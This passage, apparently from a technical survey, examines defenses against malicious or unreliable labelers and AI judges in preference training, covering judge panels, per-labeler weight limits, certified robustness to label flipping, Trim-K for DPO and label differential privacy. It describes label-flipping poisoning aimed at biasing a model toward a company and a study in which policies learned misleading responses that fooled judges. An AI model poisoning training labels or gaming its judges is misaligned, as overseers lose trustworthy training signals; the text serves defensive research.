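With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, this is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. For human annotators, the corresponding figure was 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset.

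The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel on the two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses as preference labelers do, the nine judges' votes were as informative as 2.0 independent votes.

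These results are about evaluation, and Kohli did not train a model on the panel's votes. They are compatible with a 2024 result by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of small models beat single large judges on six datasets, because, as Kohli explains, a panel can easily beat its average member and still lose to its best one. But a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, or which one is untrustworthy, can't just pick the best one.

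Human labelers show a modest gain from voting. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the majority of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. If the labelers were right 72% of the time and erred independently, a vote would reach 81%. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.)

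Shared mistakes affect accuracy and security differently. If the two honest judges on a panel of three always agree, a saboteur in the third seat never decides a vote and does no damage. The panel's accuracy is 75% with or without the attack. The danger comes from two judges that share a hidden preference, perhaps because they have the same base model. On a panel of three, they decide every vote that preference affects. Under rotation, they assign two-thirds of the labels, and if one judge is drawn for the whole run, they have a two-thirds chance of controlling it.

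Kohli's correlations concern ordinary errors, so a developer can't use them to determine how many judges share a hidden preference. Two models might make very different mistakes about logic and still favor the same company.

### Changing judges or their instructions during training

Most research on panels of AI judges concerns evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that training methods usually treat the judge as a fixed detail, often a single model. It introduces RaRE, which uses several judges to compute the reward during reinforcement learning and includes the spread of their scores in the training signal. Such a system could give less weight to responses on which the judges disagree. That would help against a judge whose scores differ noticeably from the others, but would do little against one who skews scores only when the decision is close.

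A developer can also keep one judge and vary its instructions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested this on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a judge that scores each response against a list of criteria. With a fixed list, the training judge's scores kept rising while the model's quality on a different kind of task, by a more trusted measure, peaked and then fell. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step improved that quality in most settings and did not lower the score on familiar tasks. Leaving out related criteria together helped further, but reweighting criteria by how much their scores varied did worse than no change.

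Varying the judge's instructions makes it harder for the model being trained to exploit a fixed scoring rule. It doesn't limit an untrusted judge, because the same judge still reads every response, and its hidden preferences can persist when the instructions change.

Changing judges may also fail to stop the trained model from exploiting them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them as judges in reinforcement learning. When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, the trained policy learned to get high scores from it. A second judge would have exposed this problem, because the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell.

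When the judge reasoned before scoring, some policies learned to write misleading responses that also fooled gpt-oss-120b. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, used it to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges in this experiment were honest but shared a weakness, and rotating among them would not have removed it.

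### Rules that limit each labeler's weight

Dividing labels among several judges can protect a developer more if the developer records who supplied each label. In learning theory, an attacker who corrupts a fixed share of all training items can keep a learner from approaching the best possible error rate, even with unlimited data. If the attacker instead controls a fixed minority of the sources, a learner given the source of each item can still approach that rate.

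Dekel and Shamir (2009), in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, used such records to limit each labeler's weight. They worked with support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. Training gives every example a weight between 0 and 1/N. Examples well inside the correct side of the boundary get no weight, and examples on the wrong side get the maximum. A malicious teacher's labels conflict with everyone else's, so they tend to end up on the wrong side and collect an unusually high average weight. Dekel and Shamir therefore require, for every teacher, that

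average weight of the teacher's labels ≤ average weight of all labels + c/(N√m).

The constant c sets how much leeway teachers get. The √m is there because the average over a teacher's m randomly assigned examples varies by chance, and varies less as m grows.

Their theory covers malicious teachers who collude and label however they like. It assumes that the developer assigns examples at random, that honest teachers supply most of the labels, and that malicious teachers can't see which examples the honest ones received. For an ordinary support vector machine, the damage is at most proportional to the ratio of malicious to honest labels. The new rule multiplies this bound by a factor that is small when data is plentiful and most honest examples are easy to classify. The rule usually doesn't affect honest teachers. For example, with 1,000 labels, 40 equally busy teachers (a quarter of them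 malicious), and c = 3, there is at least a 93% probability that it restricts no honest teacher.

Dekel and Shamir tested the method on Reuters news articles with 100 teachers, 5 to 40 of whom reversed all their labels. It did no worse than the ordinary method. When 40 teachers reversed their labels, it removed about 80% of the extra error on three of the six classification tasks.

They also tried a simpler version that is closer to how language models train. It processes one example at a time and shrinks the update if the teacher's average weight would otherwise exceed the limit. With 10 malicious teachers, it removed 30% to 40% of the extra error, and the benefit shrank as their number grew. It usually helped even when each teacher labeled only one topic, as long as no more than about 35% of the labels were false. A developer could track each teacher's average weight the same way in DPO,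 using σ(−βq) as the weight of each label, since false labels on easy pairs have a high weight there too.

The leeway allows a narrow attack. A labeler can have about c√m labels at full weight before the limit applies. In the earlier example, a labeler receives 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons and reverses the 40 that concern one company. With c = 1, the limit allows about 45, so it would probably not restrict this labeler. The method works best against labelers who are wrong about most things. In *Vox Populi* (2009), Dekel and Shamir study the related problem where each labeler supplies only a handful of labels, too few to judge anyone individually. They show that a developer can still remove poor labelers without paying for repeated labels.

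In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on a malicious voter's influence that doesn't depend on detecting that voter. One of them belongs to the Tournesol Association, which runs a public platform where volunteers rate online videos. Most videos on such a platform get few ratings, and some may get none from an honest person. If a malicious voter is the only one to rate a video, that voter sets its score whether the platform uses the mean or the median.

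Their requirement is that removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L. By the same rule, F malicious voters can move a score by at most F·L. One way to meet this requirement is to choose the score z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ_n|,

where θ_n is the score that voter n gave and the sum runs over everyone who rated the item. The second term alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result toward zero. At the minimum, each voter can move z by at most L in the direction of their own score, however extreme that score is. With L = 0.1, a lone voter who rates a video 100 gives it a score of 0.1. Ten voters who all rate it 1 give it a score of 1, but five who do so get it only to 0.5.

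The full voting method, Mehestan, also adjusts for people who use the rating scale differently. It provably recovers preferences that all voters share if each item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between item scores / smallest gap)²

voters. With L = 0.1 and a largest gap four times the smallest, that is 1,280 voters per item, and halving L doubles the number. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest, and much less vulnerable to malicious voters. Adding random noise in proportion to L also makes the method differentially private.

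The limit works poorly for preference labels when each response has a single labeler, because no score could then be more than L from zero. It also applies to each item separately, so a labeler who rates 1,000 responses can move every score by L in favor of the same company. A model trained on those scores can learn the pattern, as it can under label smoothing.

The bluntest rule is a cap on m. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it accepted at most 200 prompts from each user account (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This cap applied to the customers who wrote prompts, not to the contractors who compared the responses.

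### How many labels one labeler supplies in practice

About 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons for InstructGPT. For each of the 33,000 prompts in the comparison data, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise labels. If the contractors shared the work equally, each one supplied about 5,000 to 30,000 labels. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so there were usually no other labelers to outvote a bad label.

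Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue dataset was probably more concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep working with. If that share held for all 162,000 comparisons, those 20 supplied an average of about 6,500 each. The researchers assessed these workers on the quality of their writing, not their labels, and later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The workers also wrote the prompts, so random assignment couldn't prevent one who wanted to influence the model's view of a company from raising the subject as often as they liked.

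Fifty-six contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of the data.

By contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each for six conversations with AI models, which produced 68,371 rated responses. No one supplied more than a tiny share. Every rating carries a pseudonymous identifier for the person who gave it, so a developer could apply any of the rules above. PRISM also has nearly as many labelers as the summary task on which Zhang and colleagues tested labeler-level label DP.

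*UltraFeedback* (2023) is at the other extreme. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 of its responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). *UltraFeedback* describes its dataset as at least twice as large as any earlier one of its kind.

| Dataset | Labelers | Approximate share of one labeler |
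|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | 0.07% on average |
| InstructGPT | about 40 people | 2.5% on average |
| HH-RLHF | about 20 people for 80% of the data | 4% for each of the 20 |
| WebGPT | 56 people | 10% for each of the busiest five |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 100% |

GPT-4's judgments seem to have greatly affected the models that others trained on UltraFeedback. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found UltraFeedback to be the best of the preference datasets it compared. The researchers then trained separately on responses written by the strongest, middling and weakest models in the dataset. The results hardly differed, which suggests that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the quality of the responses.

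Rotation would be cheap for a dataset like this, since ten AI judges cost about as much as one if each does a tenth of the work. But each judge would still score about 25,600 responses, and a guarantee for single labels at ε = 1 becomes nearly useless after about five labels from the same judge.

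## Guarantees that hold for a fixed number of flipped labels

Judge rotation reduces a labeler's share of the labels, but it doesn't bound the harm that share can do. A certificate guarantees that flipping up to K labels can't change a stated result. If one labeler supplied m labels, a certificate for K = m covers every way that labeler could have flipped them.

The developer has to compute the certificate from labels that an attacker may already have changed. The certificate is still valid if the attacker flipped at most K labels. If no change of up to K labels can alter the model's answer, then undoing the attack can't alter it either, so honest labels would have led to the same answer.

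Most certificates are for classifiers, which pick from a short list of answers. For a model trained on preferences, the closest equivalent is a guarantee about which of two given responses it favors.

### Voting over randomly flipped copies

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, built a certificate from the same kind of random flips as randomized response. Imagine flipping every training label with probability f, training a model on the result, and repeating this many times with fresh flips. The final answer to a question is the one that most of these models give. If the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, it still wins after any change of K labels with

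K ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2f) · log((1 − f)/f)].

The formula compares two KL divergences. Changing K labels before the random flips shifts the distribution of noisy datasets by K · (1 − 2f) · log((1 − f)/f). An answer with share p keeps its majority as long as this shift is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). A slower calculation gives the exact limit, which is about twice as high.

For randomized response, log((1 − f)/f) equals ε, so we can compare this formula with the rule that Xie and colleagues derived from differential privacy. The table covers the case of two possible answers where the winner gets 99% of the votes.

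| ε | Share of labels flipped at random | Changed labels covered by the smoothing formula | Changed labels covered by the privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 13 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 323 | 22 |

The smoothing formula gives a better guarantee at small ε because the shift per label shrinks roughly with the square of ε, while the privacy rule adds the full ε for each label. But when nearly half the labels are random, getting 99% of the models to agree takes a lot of data.

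The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single model trained on one scrambled dataset. For language models, counting the votes would be very expensive because each vote requires training a model. If a developer trained 1,000 models and they all agreed, it could be 95% confident that p is at least 99.7%. At ε = 1, that certifies the vote's result against up to four changed labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided repeated training by using linear classifiers fitted by least squares. Such a classifier's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, so a formula can bound the vote. In a test with 1,800 training photos of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an ordinary classifier's answers by flipping at most 23 labels per answer. The smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of the test photos against the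 same number of flips.

It achieved this with a flip rate of one in 10,000, so most copies of the dataset contained no flips. Under the simple formula, certifying 23 changed labels at that rate requires the losing answer's share of the votes to be below 10^−184. A formula can prove that the share is that small for a linear model, but a neural network would need more training runs than is feasible.

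### Splitting the labels among many models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, dispense with random flips. They split the training data into many parts that don't overlap, train one model on each part and let the models vote. One flipped label can change only one model's vote, which narrows the winner's lead by at most two. The answer therefore stays the same if

K ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2,

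where the lead counts as one vote smaller if a tie would go to the runner-up. If 1,000 models vote 800 to 200, no 299 flips can change the answer.

The partition method's version for label attacks also lets every model learn from the whole dataset without its labels, since the attacker can't change the inputs. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 flips and kept accuracy above 93%. The linear method of Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't certify most images against 200 flips, and its accuracy was below 60%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the partition method certified half of the test images against more than 300 flips and the linear method did so against 175.

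A developer could adapt this method to untrusted labelers by putting all of each labeler's labels in the same part. By the same proof, the guarantee would then hold for a fixed number of labelers instead of labels. With 40 labelers and a vote of 30 to 10, no nine labelers could change the answer, even if each supplied thousands of labels. Unlike labeler-level label DP, the method is also useful with only three AI judges, because corrupting any one of them can't change the result of a unanimous vote.

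This method requires training a separate model for each part and running all of them on every question. Each model is also trained on less data, and the models' answers will tend to differ on close questions.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by letting the parts overlap. The method cuts the data into smaller pieces, gives each piece to d models, and trains d times as many models, so that each model still trains on the same amount of data. A corrupted item can now reach d models, but those that already vote for the runner-up can't narrow the lead any further. Suppose three models use the same piece, and two of them vote for the winner and one for the runner-up. Corrupting that piece can narrow the lead by at most four votes, whereas the simpler proof would allow for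 six.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, this raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05, 3.87 and 4.77 percentage points. The attackers in those tests could insert and remove whole images.

Both certificates assume that a single false label is enough to change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that could overturn the majority. If ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original winner, an attacker has to change four of the eight votes, so the standard certificate covers three flips. If changing each of those votes takes at least 50 flips, the attacker needs at least 200, and the new certificate covers 199.

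On CIFAR-10, ten parts analyzed this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than 1,000 parts with the standard certificate. A developer is much more likely to train ten models than 1,000. But the exact calculation relies on the simpler mathematics of infinitely wide neural networks. For networks of ordinary size, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a looser method that tracks the model's parameters during training.

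### Following every possible parameter through training

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, developed that method, which certifies a single model. Alongside each parameter, their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit that enclose every value the parameter could have reached if an attacker had changed up to K labels:

1. At the start, both limits equal the parameter's initial value.
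2. For each example in a batch, compute the range of gradients that the current limits allow.
3. For each parameter separately, find the K label changes that would push it up the most and the K that would push it down the most.
4. Move the limits accordingly and go on to the next batch.

After training, the developer checks whether every model inside the limits gives the same answer. The guarantee assumes that the attack doesn't affect the initial parameters, the order of the data or the training settings.

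The limits are often far too wide because the third step lets the attacker pick a different set of K labels for every parameter and every batch, which no real attacker could do. Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect on a toy problem with 128 examples, ten parameters and one flipped label. The intervals had a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation reduced this to 15.3, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

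On MNIST, partitioning gave stronger guarantees than abstract gradient training in every test, but it needed 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while abstract gradient training took a few seconds. Mohgaonkar and colleagues object that the limits can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

The method works better when a developer fine-tunes only the last layer of a model on large batches. In a test on retinal scans, each batch included 3,000 scans showing a condition that was new to the model. An attacker had to mislabel about 600 of them to bring the guaranteed accuracy down to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Reward models in which only the last layer is trained, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would be a natural choice for testing the method.

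### Trimming the most influential pairs in DPO

Yang and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on label-flip attacks against DPO, try to limit how far K flips can move the whole policy, rather than its answer to one question. They work with log-linear policies, where flipping a label shifts the pair's gradient by a fixed vector βv. They call the length of this vector the pair's impact score:

s = β‖v‖.

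Swapping the winner and loser reverses v but doesn't change its length, so the developer can compute the correct score even for a pair whose label the attacker has flipped.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to identify false labels and simply removes the pairs on which a false label could do the most damage. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives those K pairs less weight:

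w = exp(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ),

where rank 1 is the highest score. In the main experiment, with K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the highest-scoring pair keeps 9% of its weight, the pair halfway down keeps 30%, and the last of the 48,000 keeps almost all of it. A very small τ gives Trim-K, and a very large one gives plain DPO.

Both methods alter training even when every label is honest. Yang and colleagues therefore split the error in the gradient into two parts:

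gradient with attack and defense − clean gradient = bias from the defense + surviving attack.

For Trim-K, let δ be the highest score among the pairs that remain. Then

bias from the defense ≤ (Kδ + sum of the K highest scores)/N

surviving attack ≤ Kδ/(N − K).

Δ is the sum of these two limits, and it holds for every set of up to K flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows about the defense. However, the developer has to guess K, and will lose the guarantee if the guess is too low or discard honest data if it is too high.

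Trimming is most useful when a few pairs have much higher scores than the rest. Suppose 1% of pairs have a score of 2 and the others have 0.2. Flipping 1% of the labels can shift the gradient by 0.02 in plain DPO, but by only about 0.002 after trimming. But the limit on the bias is 0.022, so the proven total is higher with trimming than without it.

This happens with any set of scores, because the worst shift in plain DPO is at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and the same amount appears in the bias term for Trim-K. We therefore can't prove from the scores alone that trimming brings the gradient closer to the clean one. It does so only if the removed pairs would change the model in roughly the same way as the rest, which would make the true bias much smaller than its upper bound.

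### What the policy bound allows

Putting Δ into Yang and colleagues' formula, KL ≤ ½(Δ/μ)², gives a limit on the policy. Their main experiment describes each response with 384 features. Suppose β = 1, every feature difference v has length 1, the attacker flips 1% of the labels, and training can move in all 384 dimensions. Every score is then 1, and

Δ = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01/0.99 = 0.0301.

The curvature μ is β² times two factors. One is the smallest value of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the margin on a pair, and it can't exceed 1/4. The other measures how much the feature differences vary in the direction where they vary least (formally, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of vvᵀ). The 384 eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of v, which is 1 here, so the smallest can't exceed 1/384. Hence

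μ ≤ 1/4 × 1/384 = 0.00065

Δ/μ ≥ 46.2

½(Δ/μ)² ≥ 1,070, approximately.

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A divergence of 1,070 nats would mean that the attacked policy gives its typical responses about 10^465 times the probability that the clean policy gives them, so the bound is valid but too loose to be useful in practice.

The bound of 1,070 nats is the best case. The factor of 1/4 requires every margin to be zero, so the policy can't have learned anything from the labels. The theorem uses the lowest curvature in the region where training is assumed to stay. In the experiment, clean training ended at a distance of about 20 from the reference policy's parameters. If the region has that radius and v has length 1, margins can reach 20. The factor is then about 2 × 10^−9, and the bound rises above 10^19 nats.

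The assumption that training stays in this region is more informative here than the theorem. Two sets of parameters within 20 of the reference are at most 40 apart, so the conversion Yang and colleagues use, KL ≤ ½ × distance², gives a bound of 800 nats.

Of the possible changes to the assumptions, reducing the number of dimensions would tighten the bound most. If the data and the training updates vary in only ten directions, the best case falls from 1,070 nats to 0.7. If all 384 dimensions remain but the defense causes no bias, it falls to about 120. Under the original assumptions, the best case drops below one nat only if the attacker flips at most about 0.03% of the labels, or 49 of the 160,000 in the experiment. A smaller β would loosen the bound, and the common setting of 0.1 would multiply it by 100.

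Yang and colleagues also consider regularization, here a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_ref‖² that pulls the parameters back toward the reference policy. It raises the curvature from μ to μ + λ, but it can add up to λR to the bias, where R is the radius of the region. The new limit on the parameter distance is

(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ),

a weighted average of Δ/μ and R. If Δ/μ is 46 and R is 20, no choice of λ can bring the limit below 20, or the KL bound below 200 nats.

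The bound on policy divergence for a given change in parameters is also loose. One attack in the experiment moved the parameters of plain DPO by 30.7, for which the bound allows a divergence of 471 nats, but the measured divergence was 0.289 nats. The useful evidence about these defenses therefore comes from the experiments rather than the bound.

### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. The policy was a set of 384 weights on fixed text features, and it chose among 100 candidate responses per prompt instead of writing its own. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, in three ways. The random attack flipped randomly chosen pairs, the top-impact attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores, and the targeted attack used flips that together pushed training toward a chosen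 policy. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

The table shows the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy to each trained policy on held-out prompts. This measures closeness to clean DPO, not response quality. "Regularized" means with the quadratic penalty at λ = 0.001, and K is set to the true number of flips.

| Training method | No attack | Random | Top-impact | Targeted |
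|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularized Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust (debiased) DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
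| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K reduced the divergence under the top-impact attack from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the easiest case for Trim-K, because the attacker and the defender rank the pairs the same way, so the defense removes every false label. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 pairs. Trim-K also scored 0.018 on clean data with K = 48,000. Soft-Trim-K scored 0.007 in that test.

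An attacker who knew about Trim-K would flip other pairs. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the 48,000 with the highest scores, and Trim-K without regularization did worse than no defense. With regularization, Trim-K reached 0.1176, which is 9.3% lower than the 0.1296 for regularized DPO on the full data. Regularization alone accounts for about 93% of the improvement over plain DPO.

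Using impact scores to choose which pairs to remove helps against some attacks. Yang and colleagues compared regularized Trim-K with a version that removed the same number of pairs at random. Using the scores lowered the divergence by 0.028 under the top-impact attack and by 0.009 under the targeted attack, but raised it by 0.009 on clean data and by 0.004 under random flips. Removing high-scoring pairs loses more information from honest labels than removing pairs at random, so it helps only if the attacker concentrates on high-scoring pairs.

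Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues designed for random flips, did best against them and worst against the targeted attack. DR-DPO did nearly as badly against the targeted attack. It gives less weight to pairs that the policy fits poorly, and these can be the correctly labeled pairs once the policy has learned from false labels. WDPO and KLDPO, designed for data that differ from the training data, diverged least from clean DPO under the targeted attack, but they diverged almost as much with no attack.

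A single paid annotator is unlikely to control 30% of a dataset. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the targeted attack on three datasets in smaller tests, each with 6,000 training pairs. These tests compared only two responses per prompt, so their results aren't comparable with the figures above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Trim-K | Regularized DPO | Regularized Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
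| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 5%, which is closer to one busy annotator's share, the defenses changed the policy more than the attack did. Regularization at least doubled the divergence, and trimming without regularization never clearly helped.

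Choosing K is also difficult in practice. With 20% of labels flipped, the researchers picked K by comparing each trained policy with the clean policy, which a real developer doesn't have. The best K was usually 0 (no trimming) without regularization and 32%, the highest value they tried, with it. Regularized Trim-K beat plain DPO at every K, but regularized DPO also beat plain DPO.

Yang and colleagues also tried the methods on a tiny neural network with eight hidden units, which their theory doesn't cover. Under a 30% targeted attack, the divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.141 for regularized DPO and 0.115 for regularized Trim-K. A neural network's impact scores change during training, and recomputing them every 500 steps lowered the divergence for regularized Trim-K to 0.106. Trim-K without regularization again did worse than plain DPO, at 0.297.

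### Certificates compared with differential privacy

A certificate gives full protection up to K flipped labels and none beyond that, while a privacy guarantee weakens gradually. With partitioning and an 800-to-200 vote, 299 flipped labels cannot change the answer. Under label DP, even with ε as low as 0.01, the same 299 flips could raise the probability of an unwanted outcome from 1% to 20%. But label DP limits the probability of every outcome, including ones the developer never thought to check, whereas the certificate covers only one question.

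This difference matters if a labeler wants to change a general tendency. Flipping 200 labels might turn an 800-to-200 vote into 600 to 400 on thousands of questions. The certificate for each question would still hold, even though the models would now favor the labeler's company more often on all of them. Yang and colleagues' KL bound would cover such a shift because it applies to every prompt, but it is far too loose to rule it out.

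Unlike randomized response, partitioning doesn't depend on secrecy. The guarantee holds even if a labeler knows how the developer split the data and which random seeds the training used. However, certificates provide no privacy. An answer that is stable against any one labeler can still depend visibly on the labels as a whole, and the trained models can reveal individual labels through other answers.

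Differential privacy must also hold for every possible dataset, including ones where a single label would change the result, whereas a certificate needs to hold only for the dataset at hand and can rely on a clear majority there. Sosnin and colleagues use this to improve private predictions. When their limits show that an answer is stable for the actual data and for similar datasets, the developer can add less noise and still satisfy differential privacy.

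## Experiments on the alignment quality lost to label privacy

Random flips make each label less informative, so a developer who wants label privacy needs more labels. With randomized response, reaching the same accuracy takes about ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))² times as many labels, or 1.2 times at ε = 3, 4.7 times at ε = 1 and 17 times at ε = 0.5. In experiments, language models trained at ε = 1 have come fairly close in quality to models trained without privacy, provided the training corrects for the noise.

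### The predicted price

The factor is the variance of a debiased label, with labels coded as +1 or −1. If labelers split evenly on a comparison, an unscrambled label has a variance of 1. Debiasing multiplies a scrambled label by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which raises its variance to the square of that number. When 90% of labelers agree, an unscrambled label has a variance of only 0.36, but scrambling and debiasing add as much variance as before, so privacy increases the variance by a larger factor.

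| ε | Extra labels if labelers split evenly | Extra labels if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 times as many | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 4.7 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 45 times |
| 0.1 | 401 times | 1,111 times |

These figures are for estimating what share of labelers favors a response. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training a reward model has a similar cost if someone scrambles each label before the developer sees it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, with bounded features and weights. The squared estimation error is then at least on the order of

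d/N + d/((e^ε − 1)²N).

The second term is the error that privacy adds. It shrinks with N at the same rate as the ordinary error in the first term, so collecting more data never makes it negligible by comparison.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* extends this to the trained policy. It measures the gap to the best policy in terms of the training objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and proves an upper bound on the gap that shrinks as 1/N. Random flips at ε = 1 affect this bound as much as cutting N by a factor of 4.7. For ε up to 1, a lower bound of the same order shows that no other method using locally scrambled labels could do much better. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a true reward in the class the developer considers, and a reference policy that already produces the best policy's responses often enough. The upper bound also includes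 a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward.

Privacy can add less error if the developer sees the true labels and adds noise during training. Chowdhury and colleagues show that quadrupling the number of labels halves the ordinary error and cuts the error from this central form of privacy to a quarter. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) gives a stronger result for a finite set of prompts and responses with linear rewards. Its method adds Gaussian noise to the share of labelers who preferred one response to another. With enough data, the chance of choosing a wrong response falls exponentially, and privacy no longer changes the order of the exponent.

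That result depends on many people comparing the same two responses. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the privacy noise in the share has a standard deviation of 0.0097 for a pair with 1,000 labels, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of 0.016. But most pairs in a language model's preference data have only one label, and for those the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7, even though the share must lie between 0 and 1.

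### Why methods for image labels carry over poorly

Researchers first tried label DP in deep learning on image classifiers. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021) narrows the random draw to the labels that seem plausible for an image. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021), by Malek, Mironov and colleagues, studies two other approaches. PATE trains separate models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. ALIBI adds noise to each label and then uses Bayes' rule to turn the result into a soft label.

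Limiting the random draw to plausible classes helps when there are many classes. With ten classes and ε = 1, randomized response keeps the true label only 23% of the time, but if prior knowledge leaves two plausible classes, it keeps the label 73% of the time. A preference label has only two possible values, so there is little to narrow. Jiang and colleagues also object that the image methods rely on assumptions about labels and tasks that preference training doesn't satisfy, so they use plain randomized response as their baseline.

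### How PrivDPO randomizes a pair

Since flipping a label changes a pair's DPO gradient only along the vector v, noise in any other direction would hide nothing. Their own method, PrivDPO, therefore randomizes only the weight σ(−βq) that multiplies v:

1. Compute the pair's weight from the policy's current probabilities, which DPO has to do anyway.
2. With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), raise the weight by 1/(e^ε − 1). Otherwise, lower it by 1 + 1/(e^ε − 1).
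3. Multiply the pair's loss by the new weight divided by the old one, treating this ratio as a constant.
4. Average the losses over the batch and update the model as usual.

At the start of training, every weight is 0.5. At ε = 1, the second step changes each weight to 1.08 with probability 73.1% or −1.08 with probability 26.9%. The average weight is still 0.5, as in plain DPO, but a negative weight trains the policy toward the response the labeler rejected.

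The noise partly cancels within a batch. If all 64 pairs in a batch had the same v, their average weight at the first step would be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.12 at ε = 1 or 0.25 at ε = 0.5. The developer rescales only the loss, so there is no need to store or edit the gradients of individual pairs, each of which takes up more than 100 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters.

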